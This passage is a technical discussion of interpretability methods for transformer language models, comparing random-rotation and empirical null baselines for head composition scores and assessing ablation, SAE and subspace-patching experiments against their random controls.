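The $a_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_\ell$, so the squared norm of the sum is the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing by the squared norms of $R$ and $W$ gives the weighted average, where $p_k$ is again channel $k$'s share of the reader's squared singular values and $q_\ell$ is channel $\ell$'s share of the writer's.

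Now rotate the writer's output directions at random, all together, as one would turn a rigid object. The singular values stay as training left them, so $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ don't change. Only the cosines do. The scores over all possible rotations form the rotation null distribution. Its mean is the $1/d$ derived earlier, and its variance has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[C^2\right] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

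The sum $\sum p_k^2$ is 1 if one channel has all the strength, and 1/64 if 64 channels share it equally. Because the formula uses each pair's own singular values, Wang can calculate a z-score for every pair of heads without drawing random samples.

One pair that Wang examines in detail runs from head 4.7, the identity head, to the S-inhibition head 8.10. Its z-score is 15.7, and two perfectly perpendicular heads with the same singular values would score −36. We can calculate $C$ from these two scores. A perpendicular pair has $C^2 = 0$, so the mean of 1/768, or 0.00130, must be 36 standard deviations above zero, which makes one standard deviation about 0.000036. The observed $C^2$ is therefore 0.00130 + 15.7 × 0.000036, or 0.00187, so $C$ is 0.043.

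The chance level of $C$ is 0.036, so a score of 0.043 is only 20% above chance. Its z-score is still 15.7, because $C$ hardly varies under random rotation. The spread is about what two heads with 48 equally strong channels each would have. If each head had a single channel, the same score would have a z-score of 0.3.

Wang also drew 4,000 random rotations for this pair. The resulting distribution was close to normal, with a slight skew to the right.

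### What the census found

The table gives the share of head pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, and then the share at least two below. Under a normal null distribution, about 2.3% of pairs would fall in each group.

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
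| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160M | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70% to 89% of head pairs, depending on the model, score more than two standard deviations from chance, so the trained weights are clearly not randomly oriented. In GPT-2 small, most pairs score above chance for queries and keys, so the 2021 claim that most pairs score below random matrices holds in this model only for values.

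Wang calls pairs with a z-score of 2 or more *super-coupled* and those with −2 or less *avoidant*. An avoidant pair overlaps less than it would if randomly oriented, but usually still overlaps a good deal. The median avoidant pair for K-composition in GPT-2 small has a z-score of −8. If its null distribution is as wide as that of the pair above, its score is 0.032, compared with 0.036 expected by chance.

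V-composition is mostly avoidant in every model, in line with its small contribution in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied. Wang describes this as active suppression and leaves the reason open. But the overlap could also be low because of how the stream as a whole is laid out. Suppose that heads write to 400 of the 768 dimensions, value matrices read from 400, the two sets share 150, and no head has adjusted to any other head in particular. Random orientation within those sets would give an average $C^2$ of 150/(400 × 400), or 0.00094. With the same spread as before, a typical pair would have a z-score of −10, which is also the median for avoidant V-composition pairs in GPT-2 small.

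In GPT-2 small, heads and neurons in every layer (numbered 0 to 11) tend to read the embedding more than expected by chance. For neurons, this tendency grows with depth. The share of neurons above chance exceeds the share below it by 8 percentage points in layer 0 and by 88 in layer 11. The position matrix overlaps strongly with the heads in layers 1 and 2 and weakly with almost all others. Heads in layer 0 overlap little with those in layers 1 to 7, but strongly with those in layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding. Much of the super-coupling is between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later, while heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly overlap with one another less than expected by chance.

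### Pairs of neurons

For two neurons, the null distribution is the exactly known distribution of the cosine between two random directions. The table compares it with the cosines of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small.

| Absolute cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
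| 0.50 | practically none | 2,066 |

Among that many random pairs, the largest cosine would typically be 0.22, but the largest in GPT-2 small is 0.89. Wang calls a pair a wire if its cosine is beyond 0.5, and finds wires in every model, though their number varies. GPT-Neo-125M has 376 wires among as many candidate pairs as GPT-2 small has. Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 among over 200 times as many candidates.

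Almost all other neuron pairs look random. In GPT-2 small, the spread of the cosines agrees with the formula to within 3%, and about 0.02% of pairs have cosines beyond 0.2. This makes the evidence for the strongly aligned pairs better than the evidence for heads, because a broad geometry shared by all neurons would widen the whole distribution.

However, there are fewer separate facts than pairs. If 46 neurons wrote along one direction and 45 later neurons read along it, they would form 2,070 pairs, slightly more than the number of wires in GPT-2 small. The absolute cosine also ignores sign, so the first neuron in a wire may lower the second's input.

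On ordinary text, the activations of wired neuron pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so the wiring is related to how the neurons activate. But the correlation doesn't prove that the later neuron responds to the earlier one, because both may read the same feature from the stream.

### Initialisation and training

In a randomly initialised model of GPT-2's shape, 2% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance and another 2% scored more than two below, for all three kinds of composition. Untrained Pythia-160M gave almost the same result. Random initial weights favour no orientation, so the null hypothesis is true of them. The check confirms that the formulas and code work, but it can't show that random orientation is the right comparison for a trained model.

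EleutherAI published checkpoints of the Pythia models at many points in training, so Wang could repeat the census as the weights changed. These are the shares above and below chance in Pythia-160M:

| Training step | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 66% / 8% | 22% / 45% |
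| 16,000 | 58% / 22% | 71% / 15% | 25% / 56% |
| 143,000 | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |

Super-coupling appeared first, and most of the avoidance developed after step 1,000. Pythia-2.8B showed the same order. At step 1,000, 56% of its V-composition pairs were above chance and none were below. In the final model, 27% are above and 50% are below. The public files for steps 0 and 16,000 contain the finished weights, so this larger model has no usable starting point.

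Early in training, most query and key scores are above chance and none are below, which suggests a common cause. Training may first concentrate many heads' weights in the same part of the stream, which would raise nearly all the scores together. Specific connections could develop within that part later. The census can't distinguish this explanation from thousands of connections forming separately.

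### Why a significant pair may be ordinary

Under the rotation null, all directions of the stream are equally likely. Suppose training left 168 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions almost unused, and all heads were randomly oriented within the other 600. The expected $C^2$ would rise from 1/768 to 1/600. With the standard deviation from the worked example, a typical pair would have a z-score of 10, even though no two heads were specially connected.

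This kind of shared geometry accounts for much of the alignment in at least one other measurement, which used activations. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) measured the cosine between a head's output at one token and the same head's value vector for that token. Their baseline replaced that value vector with one from a random earlier token in the same text. In Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine was 0.340 and the baseline was 0.198. Across nine models with 5,408 heads, the baseline accounted for between 48% and 63% of the alignment. Random directions have an average cosine of zero, so a comparison with them would have counted all of the alignment as specific to the token.

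The weights of GPT-2 small also share structure unrelated to direct communication. For example, Yamagiwa and colleagues found overlap between the query matrices of different heads. Wang accepts that uneven geometry makes the random comparison too lenient for the embedding, position and unembedding matrices, and doesn't use the comparison to select individual connections for any class.

Testing for significance against random orientation would in any case filter out too few connections. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 47% of the head pairs in GPT-2 small have a z-score of at least 2. A map of all these connections would have about 13,400 lines between 144 heads.

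### Comparing trained pairs with each other

The second baseline, called an empirical null distribution, comes from the trained scores themselves. Bradley Efron developed the approach for problems such as screening thousands of genes at once. For the heads of GPT-2 small, it works as follows.

1. Sort the 28,512 possible connections by type (Q, K or V) and by the number of layers between the two heads. This gives 33 groups, which range from 1,584 pairs of heads in neighbouring layers to 144 pairs eleven layers apart.
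2. Find the median score in each group.
3. Find how far each score lies from that median, ignoring the sign, and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Multiplying it by 1.4826 turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation, if the ordinary scores are normally distributed.
4. Subtract the group's median from each score and divide by that estimate:

$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \mathrm{median}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

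5. Convert each $z_e$ into a p-value, the probability that a normal variable would be at least as large.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately to the Q-, K- and V-composition pairs, to decide which p-values are small enough.

The baseline uses medians because the strong connections it is meant to detect would distort a mean and standard deviation. For example, the scores 0.034, 0.035, 0.036, 0.037 and 0.060 have a median of 0.036 and a MAD of 0.001, so the last score has a $z_e$ of about 16. Using the mean and standard deviation, its z-score would be only 1.8, because the last score raises both. When Wang used means and standard deviations on the real scores, the estimated spread grew by a factor of up to five, and 61% of the connections selected using medians were no longer selected.

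The last step deals with the number of tests. Even if no pair were exceptional, a cut-off of $z_e = 2$ would let through about 650 of 28,512. Benjamini and Hochberg's method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected pairs. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

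The procedure then keeps the $k$ smallest p-values. If it selects 350 of the 9,504 K-composition pairs, the cut-off is 0.0018. If all the pairs were ordinary, about 17 would fall below this cut-off by chance, which is 5% of 350. The cut-offs in GPT-2 small lie between 2.8 and 3.2 standard deviations.

The procedure leaves 1,051 connections, or 3.7% of the candidates. Estimating the spread from the interquartile range instead leaves 987, all but one of them among the 1,051. In the two larger Pythia models, about 115,000 of 1.5 million candidates remain.

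### Two baselines, two questions

The rotation null tests whether a pair differs from randomly oriented weights, while the empirical null tests whether it differs from other trained pairs of the same type at the same distance. A pair can easily differ from the random weights without differing from the other trained pairs. For example, the connection from head 4.7 to head 8.10 is 15.7 standard deviations from chance, but over a quarter of K-composition pairs in GPT-2 small have z-scores above 16, and about one in eight V-composition pairs has a z-score above 15.

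Thousands of V-composition pairs in GPT-2 small overlap significantly less than expected by chance. But only 28 pairs, nearly all of them V-composition, fall as far below their group's median as a connection must be above it to be selected. Low overlap is therefore normal for V-composition, which fits an explanation based on overall layout better than one based on particular heads avoiding each other.

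The choice of baseline also affects how far apart coupled heads appear to be. Against random orientation, much of the strong coupling in GPT-2 small spans one to three layers. Among the selected connections, the proportion of linked head pairs rises from 6.4% for neighbouring layers to 12.5% for heads eleven layers apart, and Wang concludes that communication is long-range. But each distance has its own median and spread, so the increase means that a larger share of distant pairs are outliers for their distance. It doesn't show that distant pairs overlap more than close ones.

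### How far to trust the selected connections

The 28,512 tests are not independent. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small is the writer in 132 pairs for each kind of composition, so anything unusual about its output directions affects the scores of all those pairs. For example, the previous-token head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score of any writer with each of the five induction heads. This result comes from the weights alone and agrees with the known mechanism. But Yamagiwa and colleagues found that 4.11 overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads, so the five high scores are partly due to the same property of 4.11.

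Benjamini and Hochberg proved their 5% limit for independent tests, and it also holds for some kinds of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence among 9,504 tests, the procedure guarantees only a rate below 49%. The true rate is probably much lower, but Wang doesn't discuss this kind of dependence. One remedy would be to apply the same rotation to all of a head's output directions and recalculate its scores with every later head, so that the simulated scores depend on one another as the real ones do.

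The p-values also assume that the tails of the score distribution are normal. The rotation null was close to normal for the pair Wang sampled, but the trained scores within each group may not be. If ordinary scores followed a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has somewhat heavier tails, about 1.3% would exceed a cut-off of 2.9 instead of 0.2%. About 370 of the 28,512 candidates would then pass by chance, roughly seven times as many as the procedure allows for.

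The second test uses the raw score $C$ rather than the z-score from the first, so it doesn't account for how many strong channels each head has. Two heads with one dominant channel each are far more likely to reach a high score by chance than two heads with evenly spread channels, but the test compares both pairs with the same median and spread. Requiring a pair to pass both tests would help.

The method assumes that most pairs in a group are ordinary and only a few are real connections. Wang therefore doesn't apply it to the embedding, which nearly every head reads. But most head pairs differ from chance too, so their group medians may already include real communication. Even if exactly 5% of the discoveries were false, "false" would only mean that a pair belongs with the typical trained pairs, which may still exchange information.

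Wang also sorts the heads into communities, using a standard algorithm that looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. It usually finds five in GPT-2 small. Modularity, the usual measure of how well such a division fits, is 0.28, but approximations for random graphs with as many heads and links give about the same value. The stability of the result is better evidence, since all five induction heads and two of the three name movers fell into the same community in each of ten runs. Random assignment to communities of the same sizes would put the five induction heads together about once in 440 times.

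No one appears to have independently replicated the map or published criticism of it as of October 2026, though Wang has released the code and the random seeds.

The weights show which connections are possible, but a model may hardly use some of them. A head may rarely write along the directions it shares with a later head, or the later head may attend to other tokens. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* instead starts from the attention in a running model and looks for low-dimensional features that components write to tokens and that provably cause a head to attend to those tokens.

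A precisely measured overlap doesn't necessarily predict behaviour either. Basavaraj and Kumar removed the part of each head's output that was parallel to its own value vector, one head at a time, and recorded the change in loss. Their alignment measure was almost perfectly repeatable between two halves of the text, but its rank correlation with the change in loss was 0.46 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-160M and −0.03 in Pythia-410M. Noise in the measured losses partly explains the weak correlations in the Pythia models. Wang ablated only one of the five communities in the communication map, the one that contains the induction heads, so what the other four do is still unknown.

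## Interventions compared with random controls

An overlap in the weights shows only that one component could influence another. Interventions test whether the model depends on that influence, and they give stronger evidence when the random control closely matches what was changed. For example, a random set of heads may be the right size but sit in less important layers, and a random direction may have the right length but point where the model's activations hardly vary.

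### Removing one part of a head

The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit shift the attention of name mover head 9.9 away from the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues measured this with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score averages about 0.7 in GPT-2 small.

Setting one singular value of an S-inhibition head's OV matrix to zero removes one of the head's 64 single-channel parts. In edits to one head at a time, removing the part with the highest composition score lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it made little difference. The drops are probably small because the other three heads still send the signal. Removing the head's other parts served as the control, and in most heads only one or two parts had a large effect.

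The parts differ in strength, so one of them might matter only because it writes longer vectors. To test this, Merullo and colleagues also tried keeping a single part of each S-inhibition head. The average score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3 when they kept the parts that had mattered most, and to 0.04 when they kept the parts with the largest singular values, so strength doesn't explain the result.

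Next, they replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that part 8.10.1 writes along, using 200 sentences, half of which mention the right name first. Negative multiples made the name mover avoid whichever name came first, and positive multiples made it avoid the second. The inserted vector was the same for every sentence, so it contained no information about the names, and the direction must encode which position to avoid.

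The same intervention on random heads did not switch the names. Neither did intervening on part 8.3.0, which is a stricter control because it has a high composition score with the same name mover. Intervening on 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score somewhat, but the change did not depend on the order of the names.

Merullo and colleagues also used three S-inhibition parts together on a task where the prompt lists some objects and repeats all but one, and the model must name the missing one. They tried 21 values along each of the three directions, or 9,261 combinations, and chose a region for each possible position of the answer in the list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. However, choosing the region by the answer's position gives the model a hint about the answer. Searching a random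 three-dimensional subspace in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the hint and how much from these particular directions.

### Freezing a community of heads

Wang tested the community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small that contains all five induction heads. Each prompt has a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. The model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. Wang calls the difference between the average losses on the two blocks the induction gain. In the intact model the losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, so the gain is 12.40. (The loss in nats is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens would give 10.8.)

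Wang froze a head by replacing its weighted average of values with the mean over many prompts, so that the head wrote the same vector for every input. For each group of heads, Wang also froze five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer as the original group.

| Frozen heads | Number | Gain destroyed | Median of random groups | Highest of random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
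| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Remaining community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The whole community matters far more for copying than typical heads in the same layers. Freezing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the damage was fairly specific. But much of the effect comes from the five induction heads, which researchers can identify from their behaviour without a map of the weights.

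The 25 other heads are a better test of the map. Freezing them destroyed 72.9% of the gain, although freezing 4.11 alone destroyed 1.9% and freezing the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5%. Wang attributes this to redundancy, as in self-repair. It's still unclear whether the map identified the right 24, because the random groups needn't include 4.11. Freezing 4.11 with 24 random heads would show whether almost any large group has the same effect. For the 24 heads on their own, one of the five random groups did more damage, so that result doesn't stand out from chance. Five draws are also very few, since a group no different from the random ones would do more damage than all five one time in six.

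Wang repeated the test on five more models. The size-matched control draws heads from outside the community and ignores layers.

| Model | Community heads | Gain destroyed | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
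| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is convincing in GPT-2 small and medium. The controls did noticeably more damage in GPT-2 large and Pythia-160M, and freezing the community in GPT-2 large also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In GPT-Neo, random groups did almost as much damage as the community. Wang considers this consistent with the fragile geometry of GPT-Neo's residual stream, where a single dimension holds 43% of the variance, and doesn't count the model as evidence.

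Large groups are hard to match with random controls. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched control therefore had to reuse 222 of the community's heads, which may be why it destroyed 90.5% of the gain. The size-matched control froze 443 of the 581 heads outside the community and destroyed only 2.9%, so copying depends on heads inside the community. But the community is too large to narrow the search very far.

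Wang also ranked neurons by how strongly the weights connect them to the induction heads. Freezing the top 1,000 in GPT-2 small removed 19.5% of the gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160M, freezing the top 1,000 removed 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random neurons, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, compared with 0.09 for the random neurons. Freezing only the top 300 in Pythia-160M removed 4.2% of the gain, while freezing one random group removed 17.9%.

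Wang cites a 2026 study by Xu that uses a similar control. It groups heads that tend to be active together, then compares the effect of ablating each group with the effect of ablating matched random groups.

### Deleting two directions of the stream

Wang's other experiment deletes directions from the stream instead of freezing heads. To find them, Wang scores each direction $v$ of length 1 against every query, key, value and output matrix in the model, along with the embedding, position and unembedding matrices. If $X$ is one of these matrices, arranged so that each column is a direction in the stream, the total squared composition score is

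$$v^\top S\, v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{X X^\top}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

The leading eigenvectors of $S$ are the directions that the matrices use most heavily. From the top ten, Wang picks the two with the highest ratio of position information to token information, because induction depends on where tokens are. Pythia models have no position matrix, so for them this choice depends on activations on random text as well as on the weights.

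The deletion replaces $x$ with $x - VV^\top x$ before every layer and before the unembedding, where the columns of $V$ are the two chosen directions. The table shows how much of the induction gain the deletion destroyed, followed by the rise in loss, in nats, on ordinary text. It also shows the results of deleting the two directions with the most variance in the activations (activation PCA), the two main directions of the position matrix (position PCA), and random planes.

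| Model | Wang's directions | Activation PCA | Position PCA | Random planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / +1.6 | 87.4% / +7.0 | 31.3% / +0.4 | 0.2% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / +3.4 | 88.5% / +7.7 | 2.3% / +0.1 | 1.3% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / +1.3 | 86.6% / +3.4 | 2.0% / +0.0 | 0.1% / +0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% / +8.1 | 42.0% / +3.8 | 32.1% / +4.2 | 3.0% / +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / +9.7 | 78.0% / +7.2 | 87.9% / +6.5 | 0.2% / +0.0 |
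| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / +8.6 | 84.5% / +8.2 | 68.1% / +9.3 | 0.2% / +0.0 |

Wang concludes that the two directions carry the model's ability to copy. Intervening on them destroys 82% to 96% of the gain, while intervening on random planes destroys at most 3%. But intervening on the two directions also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A rise in loss of 1.3 nats means the model gives the right token about a quarter of its former probability on average. A rise of 9.7 nats, as in Pythia-2.8B, divides that probability by about 16,000. Unless the intact Pythia-2.8B has a loss below about 1.1 nats, the damaged model predicts ordinary text worse than uniform guessing would, so its failure to copy is unsurprising.

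The evidence is better for some GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, deleting Wang's directions raised the loss on the second block from 0.25 to 11.89 nats but barely changed the loss on the first. Deleting the activation PCA directions removed slightly less of the gain and raised the loss on the first block by almost 6 nats, so it did much more general damage. In the three Pythia models, deleting Wang's directions raised the loss on ordinary text by between 8 and 10 nats, and there is little sign that these directions affect copying in particular. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the position PCA directions removed slightly more of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by less.

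The random planes match Wang's directions in number but not in how much of the stream vector they remove. A random plane contains on average 2/768, or 0.26%, of a stream vector's squared length in GPT-2 small, and 0.05% in Pythia-6.9B. Directions that many components use are likely to contain much more. Comparing against random planes therefore shows that the chosen directions matter, but not that they matter specifically for copying. A closer control would delete other pairs from the same ten candidates. The 45 possible pairs would give a small null distribution for the selection rule. Wang tested one of these in Pythia-160M, where deleting the pair with the largest eigenvalues eliminated 46% of the gain.

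A seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, is missing from the table because random planes already destroyed 60% to 98% of its gain. Without the random control, almost any two directions in GPT-Neo would have looked essential for copying.

Other kinds of in-context information may need many more than two directions. Wang cites a 2026 finding by Tang and colleagues that a subspace of roughly 70 dimensions carried most of the causal effect of task information in Llama-3-8B.

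### Which random direction to use

The choice of random direction can change the conclusion. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced stream vectors in GPT-2 small with their SAE versions on two million tokens. Gurnee measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. As a control, Gurnee replaced each vector with a random point as far from the original as the SAE version was.

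The SAE versions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Changing a single token still gave a ratio above 2, so the gap didn't come from errors building up over a text. The gap also varied between tokens, with some SAE errors no worse than random ones and others far more damaging. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed concentrated in directions that affect the model's predictions.

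Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with other random directions. Gurnee's directions were isotropic (every direction was equally likely), but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If activations varied in only 100 of the 768 dimensions, only 13% of the squared length of an isotropic change would lie in those dimensions.

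Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction. Two of them use artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones.

| Direction | Construction | Subtracts the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random direction | No |
| Artificial difference | From the original towards an artificial activation | Yes |
| Artificial mixture | Difference between two artificial activations | No |
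| Real difference | From the original towards another real activation | Yes |
| Real mixture | Difference between two other real activations | No |

Moving all the way from $x$ to another activation $x'$ removes $x$, since $x + (x' - x) = x'$, whereas adding a mixture $x_1 - x_2$ keeps $x$ in the sum. As expected, the difference directions $x' - x$ changed the predictions more than mixtures of the same length. An earlier study co-written by Heimersheim used difference directions as its random baseline, so it partly measured the effect of removing the original activation.

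Both mixtures changed the predictions more than isotropic directions did, and by similar amounts. Compared with these stronger baselines, the SAE errors no longer looked unusual at the input to layer 6, where Lee and Heimersheim did most of their tests. The match between the errors and the baselines varied considerably across layers, so matching the covariance reduces the anomaly without fully explaining it.

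The mixtures may not be quite the right baseline either. The SAE error is $\mathrm{SAE}(x) - x$, so it subtracts whatever part of $x$ the SAE failed to reconstruct, while a mixture is independent of $x$. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about half of the error vector can be predicted from $x$ by a linear map. One could control for this by taking the SAE error from a different token and rescaling it to the same length. This would keep the directions in which SAEs typically err and remove only the error's dependence on $x$.

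The baseline also affects whether the dictionary directions seem important. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the directions of SAE features that were inactive in the text. Features from every SAE had more effect than isotropic directions. Features from some SAEs also had more effect than the artificial mixture, while those from others had less, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it uses at once. Features had larger effects in SAEs that use fewer at once.

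SAEs trained directly to preserve the model's predictions did not have more influential features than ordinary SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that some SAEs trained this way learn directions spread more evenly over the residual stream, which would make those directions more like isotropic ones.

Matching the mean and covariance of real activations still leaves out some of their structure. Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, regions where small changes have almost no effect on the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations made by adding SAE directions. Imitating the statistics and geometry of real SAE features made them behave more like real activations, but they still had no plateaus. A random baseline made from them would therefore differ from real activations in how sensitive the model is to small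 changes.

### Resampling as a shuffled baseline

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its real output on another text, instead of with an artificial vector. Across many texts, this amounts to a shuffled baseline, since it changes only which text each output is paired with.

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, uses resampling to test a whole explanation. Researchers specify which paths through the model carry the relevant information, then replace the activations on every other path with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

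One application tested the standard account of induction in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. The researchers measured the model's loss when predicting what follows tokens after which induction is often useful. This loss was 0.160, and running the two induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213. They scored each explanation by how much of this difference it recovered, so a loss of 0.213 would score 0% and a loss of 0.160 would score 100%.

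In the standard account, an induction head gets its queries and values directly from token embeddings and its keys from the previous-token head. The researchers tested these claims separately and together, then refined the account step by step.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
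| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Allows for heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account recovers only about a third of the difference. The previous-token head is still important, since the claim about keys scores 79% on its own, but the induction heads also use other first-layer heads and more than one earlier token. This fits the corrected composition figure for a different two-layer model, where two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

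In each row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36. We would expect this if each wrong claim removed a fixed fraction of the performance the others left. Moderate errors can therefore combine into a poor explanation even when each claim looks reasonable on its own.

A less specific explanation can also score higher. When the researchers did not modify the previous-token head or the heads that attend to copies, the combined score rose to 91%. That explanation contains fewer claims about what those heads do, so less of it could be wrong.

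### Patches that work through unused directions

Resampling uses real activations, but it can combine parts of them in ways that never occur in a normal run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead researchers who patch a subspace. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, one takes the part of an activation along $v$ from another input $A$ and leaves the rest of the activation for the current input $B$ unchanged:

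$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Even if the output changes as though the model had received $A$, the model may not store the relevant information along $v$. Makelov and colleagues show why with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so its output is $x$. The output doesn't depend on the first coordinate. The second could affect it but is always zero, and the third carries the information. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

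| Patch | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction changes the output just as well as the third coordinate does, although neither of the two coordinates it combines has any effect alone. The first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the patch moves part of that difference into the second, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant.

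MLP layers have many disconnected directions that could produce this illusion. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix of an MLP layer maps 3,072 activations to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the activation space has no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the eighth-layer MLP at the last token of IOI sentences. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but the original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from it.

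The experiment used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. Here the patch should make the model name the wrong person by swapping information about the order of the names. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. A value above 100% means that the patched model favours the wrong name on average.

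| Patch | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Doing the same in the residual stream made little difference, and they consider patches there less prone to the illusion.

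A comparison with random directions probably wouldn't have caught this. A random direction in the MLP would presumably have almost no effect, so the DAS direction would easily have beaten it. But DAS searches 3,072 dimensions for a direction that works, whereas a random control involves no search. A fairer baseline is the effect of a direction found by the same search in a place that doesn't carry the information. If the MLP layer really plays no part in this circuit, that baseline is 46.7% rather than zero.

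Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a small change in the weights, of the kind researchers use to replace a fact stored in a model. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why these edits succeed whether or not the layer stores the fact, as earlier researchers had found.

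Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are common, but regard them as an ordinary result of how networks spread information over many directions. Activations naturally vary along directions that do not affect later layers, so even a sound explanation may include a disconnected part.

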